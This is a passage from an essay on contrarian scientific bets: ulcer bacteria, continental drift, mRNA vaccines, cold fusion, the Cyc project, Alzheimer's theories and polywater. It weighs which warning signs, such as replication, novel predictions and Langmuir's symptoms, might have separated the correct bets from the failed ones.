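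So the American medical establishment endorsed the new treatment about a year after the first really clean trial. Most of the decade-long delay, which people blame on stubbornness, was the time it took to produce good evidence. The Austrian trial required no technology that was unavailable in 1985, so this evidence could have come sooner, but few people were trying to produce it.

### How alone Marshall was

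Gastroenterologists did resist. The Australian Gastroenterology Society rejected eight of the 67 submissions for its 1983 meeting, including Marshall's. In his autobiography for the Nobel Foundation, *Barry J. Marshall*, he recalls that journals turned down most of his work in 1984 and that people dismissed his results because they "simply could not be true".

Marshall describes himself as "officially unfunded" in those years, but Fremantle Hospital gave him a job and covered his costs. He explained in a 2008 interview for the Australian Academy of Science, *Professor Barry Marshall, gastroenterologist*, that tests on public patients were effectively free as long as nobody sent a bill. A charity attached to the Royal Perth Hospital lists him and Warren as recipients of its seed funding. At the end of 1984, about three years after the two men met, Australia's medical research council agreed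 to pay for the treatment trial. Procter & Gamble, which sold a bismuth medicine, later funded a fellowship for him in the United States.

Bacteriologists accepted the new bacterium quickly, and several European groups began studying it after Marshall presented it in Brussels in 1983. Some critics also took his ideas seriously. According to Thagard, one cancer researcher called them a "totally crazy hypothesis" but thought them worth trying to disprove, and eventually concluded that the infection was a major factor in stomach cancer. Marshall calls reports that he was alone "somewhat exaggerated".

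The heroic version is right that two outsiders were correct about something important and that most specialists at first thought they were wrong. But it is wrong about Palmer, and it makes the later resistance look less reasonable than it was. The bacterial theory is also incomplete. Most infected people never get an ulcer, and drugs such as aspirin cause many of the ulcers that form in the stomach itself. *The possible causes of the pandemic of peptic ulcer* (Duggan and Duggan, 2006) argues that infection doesn't adequately explain why ulcers became so common in the late nineteenth century and then declined. The researchers of 1950 who believed ulcers had several causes were right about that, though they wrongly left out bacteria.

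### Continental drift

Radomski and colleagues think whole fields rarely drop or ignore the better theory, because scientists usually split over it. Continental drift is one of the few prominent exceptions they give.

The German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then moved apart. The American geologist Frank Taylor had published a similar theory in 1910, and most of his colleagues ignored it. Wegener's theory was harder to ignore because several kinds of evidence supported it. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and rock formations seem to continue from one to the other. Fossils of the same land animals and plants occur on continents now thousands of kilometres apart, and ancient glaciers left marks in places that are now hot.

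Most geologists explained the fossils with land bridges that had since sunk into the sea. Wegener pointed out that continents consist of lighter rock than the ocean floor and float on the denser material below, so a land bridge could not sink to the bottom of the ocean. Hamilton, in *A Geologist Way Ahead of His Time*, credits him with getting this difference in density right.

His explanation of what moved the continents was much weaker. He suggested forces from the Earth's rotation and the tides, but physicists calculated that these were far too small. It was also unclear how a continent could plough through a solid ocean floor. He relied on inaccurate measurements of Greenland's position, which led him to believe that it was moving by metres a year, when the Atlantic actually widens by a few centimetres. Critics also disliked his method. The British geologist Philip Lake complained in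 1922 that Wegener "is not seeking the truth; he is advocating a cause", in a passage reprinted by the Indian oceanographic institute INCOIS in *Criticism of Wegener's continental drift*.

Oreskes (2011), in *Plate tectonics*, disputes the frequent textbook claim that geologists rejected drift because it had no mechanism, and argues that the field badly needed a new theory. Geologists had thought of mountains as wrinkles on a cooling, shrinking Earth, but the discovery of radioactive heat had undermined that idea. In 1921 the geologist Reginald Daly complained of the "bankruptcy in decent theories of mountain-building". Geologists had also accepted ice ages for decades without agreeing on what caused them. Around 1930 the British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed a mechanism for drift, slow currents of hot rock beneath the continents, which resembles the modern one. His proposal changed few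 minds, though nobody could test it at the time.

Dunja Šešelja and Erik Weber argued in 2012 that it was rational to pursue continental drift before it was credible, and that geologists who dismissed it as unworthy of pursuit were irrational even if they had good reasons not to accept it. The argument depends on whether there was useful work to do, and there was. In 1923 the Carnegie Institution of Washington paid for the South African geologist Alexander du Toit to travel to South America and compare its rocks with those at home. He found many detailed similarities. His trip is an excellent example of a cheap grant to test an unpopular idea, though the results did not persuade most American geologists.

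The decisive evidence came from the seafloor. After the Second World War, ships mapped it with sonar and towed magnetometers. The methods owed a lot to submarine warfare, and in the United States the navy provided most of the money. The surveys found long ridges on the ocean floor and, parallel to them, stripes of rock with alternating magnetism. In the early 1960s Harry Hess proposed that new floor forms at the ridges and spreads outwards. Molten rock records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as it cools, and the field occasionally reverses. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews pointed out that if the floor is spreading, each reversal should leave a matching pair of stripes, one on either side of the ridge. The widths of the stripes should also match the dates of reversals, which geologists were working out from lava on land.

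By 1966 surveys had confirmed both predictions, and most of the field changed its mind within a few years. Krill (2009), a geology professor, calls this the "sudden acceptance" of moving continents. Pellegrini (2019), in *Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate*, distrusts such accounts. In his view evidence is always ambiguous, and a controversy ends when experts agree to end it. That may describe the 1920s, but it fits the 1960s less well, when a specific set of measurements persuaded people who had opposed drift for years.

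Wegener, who died in 1930, was right that the continents had moved but wrong about how. They ride on plates that usually include some of the ocean floor, rather than ploughing through it. Fano and Macchia's *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener's Continental Drift in the Thirties* describes modern plate tectonics as quite different from his theory. More money for Wegener would probably not have settled whether continents move, because the deciding measurements required fleets of research ships that no supporter of drift could have paid for. His followers had to wait for other people's equipment, as did the researchers who built neural networks before 2012.

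### Messenger RNA

Cells make proteins by following instructions carried by mRNA, a short-lived copy of part of a gene. An mRNA vaccine delivers instructions for a piece of a virus. The body's cells then make that piece, and the immune system learns to recognise it. In principle, the same method could produce almost any protein a patient needs.

The biochemist Katalin Karikó came to the University of Pennsylvania in 1989 to work on such treatments. The majority objected that mRNA breaks down easily and that laboratory-made mRNA provokes the immune system, which attacks it as if it were an infection. They were right about what happened in experiments, including hers. Fortune (2023) reports that her cells kept dying and she couldn't work out why.

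Funders rejected many of Karikó's grant applications, and an approach to venture capitalists in New York failed, according to WIRED's *How mRNA went from a scientific backwater to a pandemic crusher*. In 1995 the university told her to give up the research or accept a demotion and a pay cut, and she took the demotion. According to Medical Brief, the university's reasons were the riskiness of the work and her lack of grant money. The university later refused her a tenure-track post, and an official told her she was "not of faculty quality" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *A Penn official once told Katalin Karikó she was ‘not of faculty quality’*, 2023).

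In 1997 she met Drew Weissman, a newly arrived immunologist, while they were competing for a photocopier. He knew how the immune system detects foreign material, and his research money helped keep the work going.

In 2005, Karikó and Weissman found a way to reduce the immune reaction to laboratory-made mRNA. Human cells chemically modify many of the nucleosides, the building blocks of their RNA. RNA made in a laboratory normally lacks these changes, and the immune system responds to it as it would to an infection. Karikó and Weissman replaced uridine, one of RNA's four nucleosides, with modified versions such as pseudouridine, and immune cells reacted much less. They later found that cells also made more protein from the modified mRNA. According to The Philadelphia Citizen, *Nature* had rejected the 2005 paper as an "incremental contribution" without sending it to reviewers.

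Before 2005, then, Karikó was betting that somebody could overcome a real obstacle, and a reviewer could reasonably doubt it. The neglect after that is harder to excuse, because the main objection had been answered. Karikó and Weissman, who had answered it, founded a company called RNARx in 2006, but it never obtained the rights to their patent. PharmaVoice recounts that the university licensed the work to a company called CellScript, and that the technology eventually reached BioNTech and Moderna. Those companies attracted huge investments while grants for Karikó and Weissman dried up. Karikó joined BioNTech in 2013. Most other people were convinced in late 2020, when the BioNTech and Moderna vaccines each prevented about 95% of symptomatic Covid cases in large trials.

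The first Covid vaccine from the German company CureVac used unmodified mRNA and prevented only about 48% of cases. This was an unplanned test of how much the 2005 discovery mattered, but a rough one, because CureVac also used a lower dose and ran its trial when newer variants were spreading.

This is the best supported of the three heroic stories. The demotion is well documented, and the discovery was essential to two very successful vaccines. The rejected applications are harder to judge, because NIH keeps its reviews of unfunded proposals confidential and the public accounts come mainly from the applicants. Weissman blames a preference for senior, well-known scientists in West Side Spirit's *The Message of Messenger RNA*. He may be right, but reviewers in the 1990s could also have rejected the proposals because nobody yet knew how to stop the immune reaction.

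Karikó was also not working alone. Other groups had been testing mRNA in animals since around 1990, and the vaccines depended on tiny fat particles, developed by other scientists, to carry the mRNA into cells. The University of Pennsylvania treated her badly, but it employed her for 24 years. Her reduced salary and a share of Weissman's laboratory were enough to keep her research going until 2005, and cost far less than the grants she failed to get.

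## Contrarian bets that failed or are still undecided

Most failed contrarian bets leave no record, but a few were famous or expensive enough to be well documented. Cold fusion and Cyc (an attempt to write down human common sense by hand) both had capable founders and loyal backers for decades, and neither has delivered what its founders promised. In Alzheimer's research, the majority view and one of its challengers both still lack a decisive result.

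### The 1989 claim

Nuclear fusion joins light atomic nuclei, and each reaction releases at least a million times as much energy as a chemical reaction. Nuclei repel each other, so fusion reactors have to heat their fuel to many millions of degrees. On 23 March 1989 two electrochemists, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, announced at a University of Utah press conference that they had achieved fusion on a tabletop. They had passed a current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. One electrode was palladium, a metal that absorbs deuterium. They reported that the apparatus gave off more heat than the current and any chemical reaction could explain.

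The two men had spent five years and $100,000 of their own money on the work, according to Physics Today. The university's president then suggested that Congress contribute between $25 million and $40 million to a $100 million cold fusion institute. A congressional subcommittee agreed to move $5 million from conventional fusion research to cold fusion, but the full committee refused.

*Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports* (Greco, 2021) summarises a strong reason physicists had to doubt cold fusion. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they nearly always produce either a neutron and light helium or a proton and tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, with about equal probability. Producing one watt of heat this way would take roughly 10¹² reactions a second, and the resulting neutrons would have killed anyone who stayed in the room. Experimenters found far too few neutrons, and only occasional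 bursts of tritium that they could not reproduce.

Palladium also looked like a poor place for fusion. The deuterium atoms inside it sit at least 0.17 nanometres apart, more than twice as far as in an ordinary deuterium molecule. Even in the molecule, fusion should be so rare that a mass of deuterium equal to the Sun's would produce about one reaction a year. Supporters of cold fusion therefore had to assume that an unknown process made ordinary helium and passed all its energy to the metal as heat.

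The heat itself was uncertain. Electrolysis splits heavy water into deuterium and oxygen. In an open cell, these gases escape and carry energy away, so the experimenter subtracts that energy from the electrical input to calculate the expected heat. But if some of the gas recombines inside the cell, its energy stays there as heat, and the calculation shows a surplus that doesn't exist. Most of the positive results came from open cells, and the reported surplus was usually much smaller than the amount subtracted.

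### What the failed replications proved

The US Department of Energy appointed a panel, which visited six laboratories and reported in November 1989. Thirteen of the 18 experiments it considered had found no excess heat. The panel described room-temperature fusion as "contrary to all understanding gained of nuclear reactions in the last half century". It advised against special funding or research centres but was sympathetic to modest support for careful experiments through existing programmes.

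Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026), in *Gatekeeping*, argue that scientists dismissed cold fusion much too quickly. They admit they are not neutral, since two of them belong to a team with government money to study it. Their best point is about replication. Fleischmann and Pons had published only a partial description of their method, so other laboratories had to improvise. The pair had also reported excess heat in only 10–20% of their palladium electrodes, while a well-known failed replication at MIT apparently tested just one.

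Even if the cold fusion claim had been exactly right, and 10% to 20% of electrodes worked, a test of one electrode would have failed at least 80% of the time. For a 95% chance of at least one success, a laboratory would have needed 14 electrodes at the 20% rate or 29 at the 10% rate. Many of the quick failures in 1989 were therefore weak evidence against cold fusion. The lack of neutrons was much stronger evidence, because even cells that seemed to produce heat didn't emit the expected neutrons.

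The unreliability also made the claim hard to disprove. In a preamble to the report, the panel noted that supporters could always dismiss a good negative experiment as one that had failed to work "for unknown reasons". An effect that appears unpredictably may be real and poorly understood, but measurement errors are often unpredictable too.

Messinger and colleagues also complain that neither the panel nor the journal *Nature*, which was openly hostile, considered what would be lost by wrongly rejecting a source of clean energy. They argue that when so much is at stake, the question should be whether there is convincing evidence against a claim, not for it. This standard seems right for deciding whether to run a cheap test, but not whether to build an institute. Anyone can promise unlimited energy, so a funder who required disproof before refusing money would soon run out. The panel's advice,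 to fund a few good experiments and nothing larger, was close to what the argument supports. But ridicule made that advice hard to follow. One *Nature* editor wondered in print whether "unrestrained mockery" would have ended cold fusion sooner.

### Thirty years of loyal support

Cold fusion had distinguished supporters, including Fleischmann, one of the world's leading electrochemists. Two Nobel laureates in physics, Julian Schwinger and Willis Lamb, proposed mechanisms for cold fusion, and Schwinger resigned from the American Physical Society over how its reviewers treated his paper. Some researchers also took physical risks. *Fatal Cold Fusion Explosion*, by Moody, Grant and Hutcheon, describes a January 1992 accident at SRI International in California that killed Andrew Riley and injured three others.

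In 2004 the Department of Energy asked 18 scientists to review the evidence for cold fusion again. About a third were at least somewhat convinced that nuclear reactions were occurring, but only one thought the evidence conclusive. According to Greco, the excess power was a few percent of the power supplied, so small calibration errors might explain it. Experimenters had found helium in five of 16 cells that produced excess heat, at levels close to the background. No reviewer wanted a federal programme, but nearly all thought agencies should consider well-designed individual proposals. This was almost the same advice as in 1989, despite 15 years of further work.

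### Google's re-examination

In 2015 Google began funding researchers to re-examine cold fusion. The programme had $10 million and about 30 researchers, according to Physics World's *‘Cold case’ of cold fusion reopened by Google-funded scientists* (2019), and stayed secret until the team published its results in *Nature* in 2019. The researchers chose three prominent claims to test.

One cold fusion claim was that excess heat appears only when palladium holds more than about 0.875 deuterium atoms per palladium atom. Palladium normally absorbs about 0.7. One team passed the threshold only once or twice in several dozen attempts, so it could not test the claim properly.

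The team had more success testing a claim that certain metal powders produce excess heat in hot hydrogen gas. It built calorimeters that could reliably detect 10% excess heat at up to 1,200°C. Over 16 months it tested 420 samples of nickel powder, and none produced excess heat. The team also repeated a type of experiment from the 1990s in which pulses of electrically charged gas had supposedly produced tritium in palladium. It ran the experiment for weeks at a time and found no extra tritium.

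The programme found no evidence for cold fusion, but its leaders suggested that the 1989 debunking might have been premature. Its results are strong evidence against the nickel claim but very weak evidence against the claim about very highly loaded palladium. Messinger and colleagues object that the experiments were not true replications, since nobody knows all the original conditions. They may be right, but if no experiment can reproduce those conditions, the original claim is also weak evidence.

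Messinger and colleagues report that the European Union then gave nearly €10 million to two projects that began in 2020. ARPA-E, a US agency for risky energy research, later put about $10 million into eight projects. It wanted one experiment that any competent laboratory could repeat, and preferred direct detection of nuclear particles to measurements of heat.

### What fusion in metal foils revives

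Two recent results have brought cold fusion back into the news. Both involve fast deuterium ions, which the 1989 experiment did not use. Physicists have known since 1934 that firing such ions into a target containing deuterium causes some fusion.

In 2025 a team led by Curtis Berlinguette, who had also worked on the Google programme, bombarded one side of a piece of palladium with deuterium ions and used an electrochemical cell to push in more deuterium from the other. Turning on the cell increased the fusion rate by 15% on average, according to the University of British Columbia's *Researchers use electrochemistry to boost nuclear fusion rates* (2025). The rate rose because the extra deuterium gave the ions more nuclei to hit. Nature Asia reported that the reactor produced about a billionth of a watt from 15 watts of input.

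The July 2026 result is more surprising. *Enhanced nuclear fusion in the sub-keV energy regime* (Karahadian, Colborne and colleagues, 2026) used a similar arrangement with palladium and titanium foils, but with much slower ions. The fusion rate should fall exponentially as the ions slow down. It did at first, but below about 2,000 electronvolts it levelled off and stayed roughly constant down to 250 electronvolts, the lowest energy tested. At that energy, the rate was more than 10¹⁸ times the prediction for isolated nuclei, mainly because the prediction is so close to zero. Physics World's *Nuclear fusion persists at ultralow energies inside metal foils* stresses that the actual rate is far too small to generate useful energy.

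Konrad Czerski's group in Poland had already seen a similar plateau in zirconium. *Thermal deuteron-deuteron fusion in metallic targets* (Czerski, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) reports it in palladium and titanium too. The two groups disagree about the cause. Karahadian and colleagues suspect that electrons in the damaged surface of the foil partly cancel the repulsion between nuclei. Czerski and colleagues think that each ion briefly heats a narrow track through the metal to around 1,000 degrees, and that deuterium already in the metal moves about and fuses there. Their evidence is that, whatever the speed of the beam, the protons from these reactions have the energy expected if the two nuclei were almost at rest. The groups' measurements agree well for palladium but not for titanium.

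These experiments revive the idea that a metal can greatly increase the rate of fusion between slow nuclei. If Czerski is right, deuterium in a metal even fuses at ordinary thermal energies, which would vindicate a weak version of what Fleischmann and Pons believed. But the experiments don't support their claim to have found a source of heat. Even the slowest ions had about 10,000 times the typical thermal energy of an atom at room temperature. And when Karahadian and colleagues switched off the beam but left the electrochemical cell running, which is the part of the apparatus most like the 1989 cell, they detected nothing above the background. The first practical use, if there is one, is likely to be compact neutron sources for scanning cargo or medicine, as Berkeley Lab's *When it comes to fusion, materials matter* (2026) suggests.

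### Cyc

Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium of American technology companies. AI programs of that time could be expert in a narrow subject and still make mistakes no child would make. Lenat thought they lacked the background knowledge that nobody writes down because everyone has it. His staff would enter this knowledge by hand as statements in formal logic, for example that people stop buying things after they die. A reasoning program would then combine the statements to answer new questions. Lenat hoped that by around the mid-1990s Cyc would have enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading.

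Symbolic AI was still the majority approach in 1984, but few of its practitioners thought anyone could enter common sense into a computer by hand. The problem was real, though, and no learning method of the day could solve it. In 1986 Lenat estimated that the job would take about 350 person-years. Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of the project puts the eventual total at about 2,000 person-years, $200 million and 30 million statements. MCC's member companies funded the work first, followed by US government agencies and corporate customers of Cycorp, which took over the project in the 1990s.

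Cyc had some commercial uses, such as helping medical researchers at the Cleveland Clinic search patient records, but it never became able to learn on its own. In a well-known early episode, its data included the facts that people have no electrical parts and that a man called Fred was shaving with an electric razor. The system treated the razor as part of Fred and output a question about whether he was still a person while shaving.

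Patient funding couldn't fix this. Nearly every statement about everyday life has exceptions, so Cyc's staff had to specify the contexts in which each one held. As the collection grew, so did the number of ways to combine statements, and programmers had to write shortcuts to keep the system from becoming hopelessly slow. More funding produced more statements but didn't make the next ones much cheaper to add. Supporters of neural networks also had to wait for more computing power, but it was getting cheaper every year whether or not anyone funded them, while the trained specialists Cyc needed were not getting cheaper to employ.

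Lenat led the project until he died in 2023. He was as persistent as Hinton or Karikó, and he had prominent supporters. Marvin Minsky, who had judged multilayer neural networks sterile, praised him in 2003 as the only researcher seriously trying to give computers common sense. Language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text, now answer the kind of everyday question Lenat had in mind. In 2023 he and the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that such models could become more trustworthy by borrowing Cyc's explicit reasoning. They may still be right, but Lenat originally bet that machines would need a large body of hand-written knowledge before they could learn common sense for themselves, and language models learned it without one.

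### Alzheimer's disease

People with Alzheimer's disease have clumps of a protein fragment called amyloid in their brains. According to the amyloid hypothesis, which John Hardy and Gerald Higgins set out in 1992, the build-up of amyloid starts the disease and causes most of the other damage. The best evidence for this is genetic. People who inherit certain rare mutations that affect how the body makes amyloid usually develop Alzheimer's in middle age.

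The amyloid hypothesis of Alzheimer's disease was the majority view, and critics complain that it left too little room for other ideas. In 2019 the journalist Sharon Begley reported in STAT, a medical news site, that researchers with other ideas had struggled for decades to get grants, publish papers and find jobs. Meanwhile, drugs aimed at amyloid kept failing. Nobody knows what the other researchers would have found with more money, so this doesn't show that the field chose badly, but it does suggest that the field had few well-studied alternatives in case the hypothesis was wrong.

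Some amyloid drugs then showed a small benefit. In a trial of about 1,800 people with early Alzheimer's, those who took the antibody lecanemab for 18 months declined 27% more slowly than those who took a placebo, a difference of 0.45 points on an 18-point scale. Scans showed brain swelling in about 13% of those who took the drug and 2% of those who took the placebo, mostly without symptoms. US regulators gave lecanemab full approval in 2023 and approved a similar antibody, donanemab, in 2024. Supporters of the hypothesis can fairly say that removing amyloid changes the course of the disease, but critics also have a fair point that patients keep getting worse even after the drugs remove most of their amyloid, and that the benefit is so small a family might not notice it.

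One rival idea is that infections, especially with herpes viruses, help cause Alzheimer's. In the 1990s, Ruth Itzhaki and her colleagues in Manchester found DNA from the cold-sore virus in the brains of elderly people, but most Alzheimer's researchers gave the finding little weight. Many healthy people carry the virus, so finding it in patients is weak evidence that it contributes to the disease.

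Better evidence came from Wales, which introduced a shingles vaccine in September 2013. Only people born on or after 2 September 1933 could get it. People born just before and just after that date should otherwise be nearly identical, but about 47% of the younger group got the vaccine and almost none of the older group did. Markus Eyting, Pascal Geldsetzer and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2025 that vaccination reduced the risk of a dementia diagnosis over seven years by 3.5 percentage points, or about a fifth. The range of uncertainty was wide, from 0.6 to 7.1 points.

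This design is much more convincing than an ordinary comparison of vaccinated and unvaccinated people, because people who choose vaccination tend to be healthier. But it doesn't show that an infection causes Alzheimer's. The study counted all dementia, the shingles virus is only a relative of the cold-sore virus, and the vaccine may have helped by stimulating the immune system generally.

A trial reported in 2025 tested the herpes idea directly. For 18 months, 120 people with early Alzheimer's and signs of past herpes infection took either the antiviral drug valacyclovir or a placebo. Those on the drug did no better, and they declined more on the main test of memory and thinking.

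Supporters of both ideas now defend them by arguing that treatment came too late, because amyloid or a virus may already have done its damage by the time someone has symptoms. This is plausible in both cases, and for amyloid it has led to large trials in people who have no symptoms yet. Testing the infection hypothesis would take a similar trial, ideally one that randomly assigns people to vaccination long before dementia is likely. The question is still open in 2026, so neither idea should be counted as vindicated or failed.

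### Failing well

A bet that turns out wrong can still have been reasonable, depending on what people knew when they made it, what it cost, and how much they could expect to learn from a failure. Berlinguette argued for the Google programme in the University of Maryland's *Scientists Revisit the Cold Case of Cold Fusion*, saying that it gave researchers "a safe environment to take the long shot".

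An example with invented numbers shows when such a long shot makes sense. Suppose cold fusion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a usable source of energy, and discovering this would be worth $100 billion. A $10 million programme certain to detect the effect would have an expected value of $100 million, ten times its cost. If the programme had only a 10% chance of detecting a real effect, its expected value would be $10 million, just enough to break even.

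Funders also learn more from a failure when the test is strong. If the strong test fails, that settles the question, and they can spend the next $10 million elsewhere. A failure on the weak test lowers the chance that cold fusion works only from 0.1% to about 0.09%, so its supporters can ask for another $10 million on nearly the same grounds as before. Much of the history of cold fusion since 1989 consists of failures on weak tests like this one.

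By this standard, the nickel-powder experiments and the valacyclovir trial failed well. The trial needed only 120 patients for a clear answer about one drug at one stage of the disease. Cyc is harder to judge. Starting it was defensible, and Lenat had said roughly when it should begin to learn by reading. The mid-1990s would have been a natural time to stop or try something much smaller, but the project went on for nearly thirty more years.

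## Whether any signs separated the right bets from the wrong ones

These histories can help a funder only if the successful bets looked different from the failed ones before anyone knew the outcome. A fair comparison therefore uses only what an outsider could have seen by a chosen date before each bet was settled.

Polywater is a third failure, after cold fusion and Cyc, though it was less unpopular than either. In the 1960s the Soviet scientists Nikolai Fedyakin and Boris Deryagin reported that water condensing in very thin glass tubes became a thick liquid that froze at −50°C and boiled at about 300°C. American chemists found that it absorbed infrared light quite differently from ordinary water and concluded that its molecules had joined into a new structure, but it was just water full of impurities. Rousseau (1992), in *Case Studies in Pathological Science*, recalls that when he and a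 colleague aimed a laser at a sample, it turned into black char. He then made polywater from heavy water, which should have changed the infrared pattern, but the pattern stayed the same. After a game of handball, he wrung out his T-shirt and found that his sweat had a strikingly similar pattern.

In the following table, "partly" means that the evidence was incomplete or disputed.

| Sign | Neural networks, 1995 | Ulcer bacteria, early 1985 | Continental drift, 1930 | mRNA, 2004 | Cold fusion, 2004 | Cyc, 1995 | Polywater, 1969 |
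|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent replication | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| Novel prediction that came true | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Effect grows with better measurement | Unknown | Unknown | No | No | No | No | No |
| Identified bottleneck | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Specific reply to the best objection | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No |
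| Proponent's strong record | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Support from adjacent fields | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Unknown | Yes |
| Outcome | Right | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

Many of these entries are judgement calls, and some depend heavily on the date. In 2004 Karikó and Weissman had no answer to the objection that the immune system attacks laboratory-made mRNA, but a year later they had a very good one. A column for neural networks in 1970 would have "no" in almost every row. Disagreement among reviewers may also be a sign, but the published accounts of these cases don't include reviewers' scores.

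### Symptoms of pathological science

The best-known warning signs come from Irving Langmuir, an American chemist and Nobel laureate. Langmuir (1953), in *Pathological Science*, a talk at General Electric's research laboratory, described honest scientists who had fooled themselves, and listed six symptoms:

- A barely detectable cause produces the largest effect, and a stronger cause doesn't produce a larger one.
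- The effect is close to the limit of detection, or takes a great many measurements to find.
- The scientists claim great accuracy.
- Their theories are fantastic and contrary to experience.
- They meet criticism with excuses invented on the spot.
- Supporters grow to about half of those involved, then gradually disappear.

One of Langmuir's examples came from Columbia University, where Bergen Davis and Arthur Barnes counted faint flashes on a screen in a dark room. They reported that the count changed sharply at certain exact voltages. Langmuir visited in 1929 and whispered to the assistant to change the voltage without telling Barnes. From then on, Barnes's counts were unrelated to the voltage.

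Cold fusion has most of these symptoms. The excess heat was small and erratic, and supporters explained the missing neutrons by assuming an unknown process. Cyc has hardly any of them, because Lenat had a working program and was wrong about what it would become, not about a measurement. Polywater also has few. Turro points out in *Toward a general theory of pathological science* that Deryagin controlled his experiments carefully and got reproducible results. His mistake was to reject the simplest explanation, contamination. Turro credits him with honestly conceding this once better tests convinced him, though Rousseau remembers polywater's supporters as much more stubborn.

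The symptoms also give false alarms. A listener at the talk objected that the early evidence for relativity, a tiny shift in the apparent positions of stars near the sun, would have fitted the list. Langmuir replied that such resemblances were only superficial, because real effects soon become clear. Within three or four years of the first reports that X-rays are waves, physicists were measuring their wavelengths precisely. His reply is reasonable, but it means funders have to wait for the most reliable symptom. The recent fusion experiments in metal foils show something like Langmuir's first symptom, since the fusion rate levels off as the ions get slower, yet two competing groups have measured it.

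Replication is a less reliable sign than one might expect. Around 1930 Fred Allison claimed to identify substances in very dilute solutions from tiny delays in flashes of light, and announced several new elements. Colleagues gave him twelve numbered samples, and he identified all of them correctly in three hours. Wendell Latimer, a chemist at Berkeley, learned the method and used it to report a rare form of hydrogen, but he could never repeat the result. Langmuir couldn't explain how either man had succeeded. In the 1980s Jacques Benveniste claimed that a solution still worked when it was too dilute to contain any of the original substance. The editors of *Nature* insisted that other laboratories repeat his experiments before they would publish the claim. They published it after two years, and investigators then found that his laboratory had done little to guard against bias or contamination.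 People who copy a method can easily copy its mistakes, so a replication counts for more if it uses a different method.

Rousseau shortens Langmuir's list and adds the symptom he considers most important: the investigator never does the experiment that could disprove the idea. This fits the cases fairly well. Marshall and Lykoudis, who were right, both sought tests. Marshall drank the bacteria, and Lykoudis begged for a trial of his ulcer pill. But some who were wrong also accepted tests. Allison agreed to a blind test, and Lenat said when Cyc should start learning by reading. Still, a funder can check for this symptom cheaply by offering to pay for the decisive experiment and seeing whether the proponents accept.

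An effect that grows with better measurement would be an excellent sign that a bet was right, if it appeared sooner. Ulcers returned much less often in patients who cleared the infection than in the others, and this gap was wider in the cleaner Austrian trial than in the first large one. The excess heat in cold fusion was still small after 15 years. But at the dates in the table, nobody had measured the right bets well enough to show such growth. Continental drift would have failed this test outright, because Wegener's figure for Greenland's speed was far too high.

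### Progress, and how long to wait for it

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that whole research programmes should be judged by how they develop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains that a programme has a "hard core" of claims that its supporters won't give up, and a "protective belt" of other assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. Such adjustments can be sensible. If the Earth goes round the sun, the nearest stars should appear to shift during the year, but for nearly three centuries after Copernicus nobody could detect this. Astronomers kept the theory, and in 1838 better instruments revealed the shift.

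Lakatos judges a programme by what its adjustments predict. A programme is progressive if each new version predicts something unexpected and at least some of these predictions come true. It is degenerating if the new versions predict nothing new or their predictions keep failing. In the extract *Science as Successful Prediction*, he accepts a theory as scientific "only if it leads to the discovery of novel facts". His favourite examples include the return of Halley's comet, which Edmond Halley predicted decades ahead using Newton's theory.

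None of the wrong bets in the table produced anything like this. Supporters of cold fusion explained failed experiments by adding conditions, such as a minimum amount of deuterium in the palladium, and the date Lenat set for Cyc passed without the learning he had promised. Continental drift did eventually have a striking success in the 1960s, when surveys found the matching magnetic stripes that Vine and Matthews had described, but that was too late to help anyone decide whether to fund research on drift in 1930.

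A surprising prediction that comes true is strong evidence for a bet, but the lack of one is only weak evidence against it. As an invented example, suppose that 5% of bets are right, and that 20% of the right bets and 2% of the wrong ones have already made a surprising prediction that came true when they apply for funding. A bet with such a prediction would have about a 34% chance of being right, while a bet without one would still have about a 4% chance.

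Lakatos accepted that a degenerating programme can recover. His friend Paul Feyerabend argued in *Consolations for the Specialist* that Lakatos's standard therefore has no practical force without a time limit, and that any limit is arbitrary: "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" An example came from Lakatos's own circle. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's help, argued that explaining group differences in IQ scores by environment was a degenerating programme compared with explaining them by heredity. In 1987 James Flynn reported large differences in scores between generations of the same populations, which heredity could not explain, and this put the environmental programme ahead.

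No time limit would have separated the right bets in the table from the wrong ones. Neural networks took 54 years to get from Rosenblatt's press demonstration to AlexNet, and continental drift took 54 years to get from Wegener's proposal to the confirmation of seafloor spreading. A funder prepared to wait that long would still be paying for cold fusion and Cyc in 2026. A funder who stopped after 20 years would have seen the ulcer research and perhaps mRNA proved right, but would have given up on neural networks and continental drift too early.

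Feyerabend is right that no such limit can determine when all scientists should give up. But a funder has an easier problem, because ending one grant doesn't stop others from continuing the work. The limit can be as arbitrary as a budget, as long as the funder and the researchers agree on it beforehand.

### Whether there is useful work to do

The criteria for pursuit proposed by Duerr and Fischer, and by Šešelja and Straßer, concern only whether work is worth doing. Cold fusion met them in 1989, at least well enough to justify a few cheap experiments, and Cyc met them in 1984, but both bets were wrong. The criteria therefore can't separate the right bets from the wrong ones, though a funder can use them to choose which piece of work to pay for next.

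An identified bottleneck is one reason to think there is useful work to do, but it is a poor sign that a bet is right. All three wrong bets had one. Supporters of cold fusion blamed failures on too little deuterium, Lenat needed more statements, and polywater came in quantities too small for many useful tests. Anyone can name a bottleneck, so it is more informative to look at what happens when it eases. Lenat's staff entered millions of statements, but adding more got hardly any easier. When Karikó and Weissman reduced the immune reaction, cells also made more protein.

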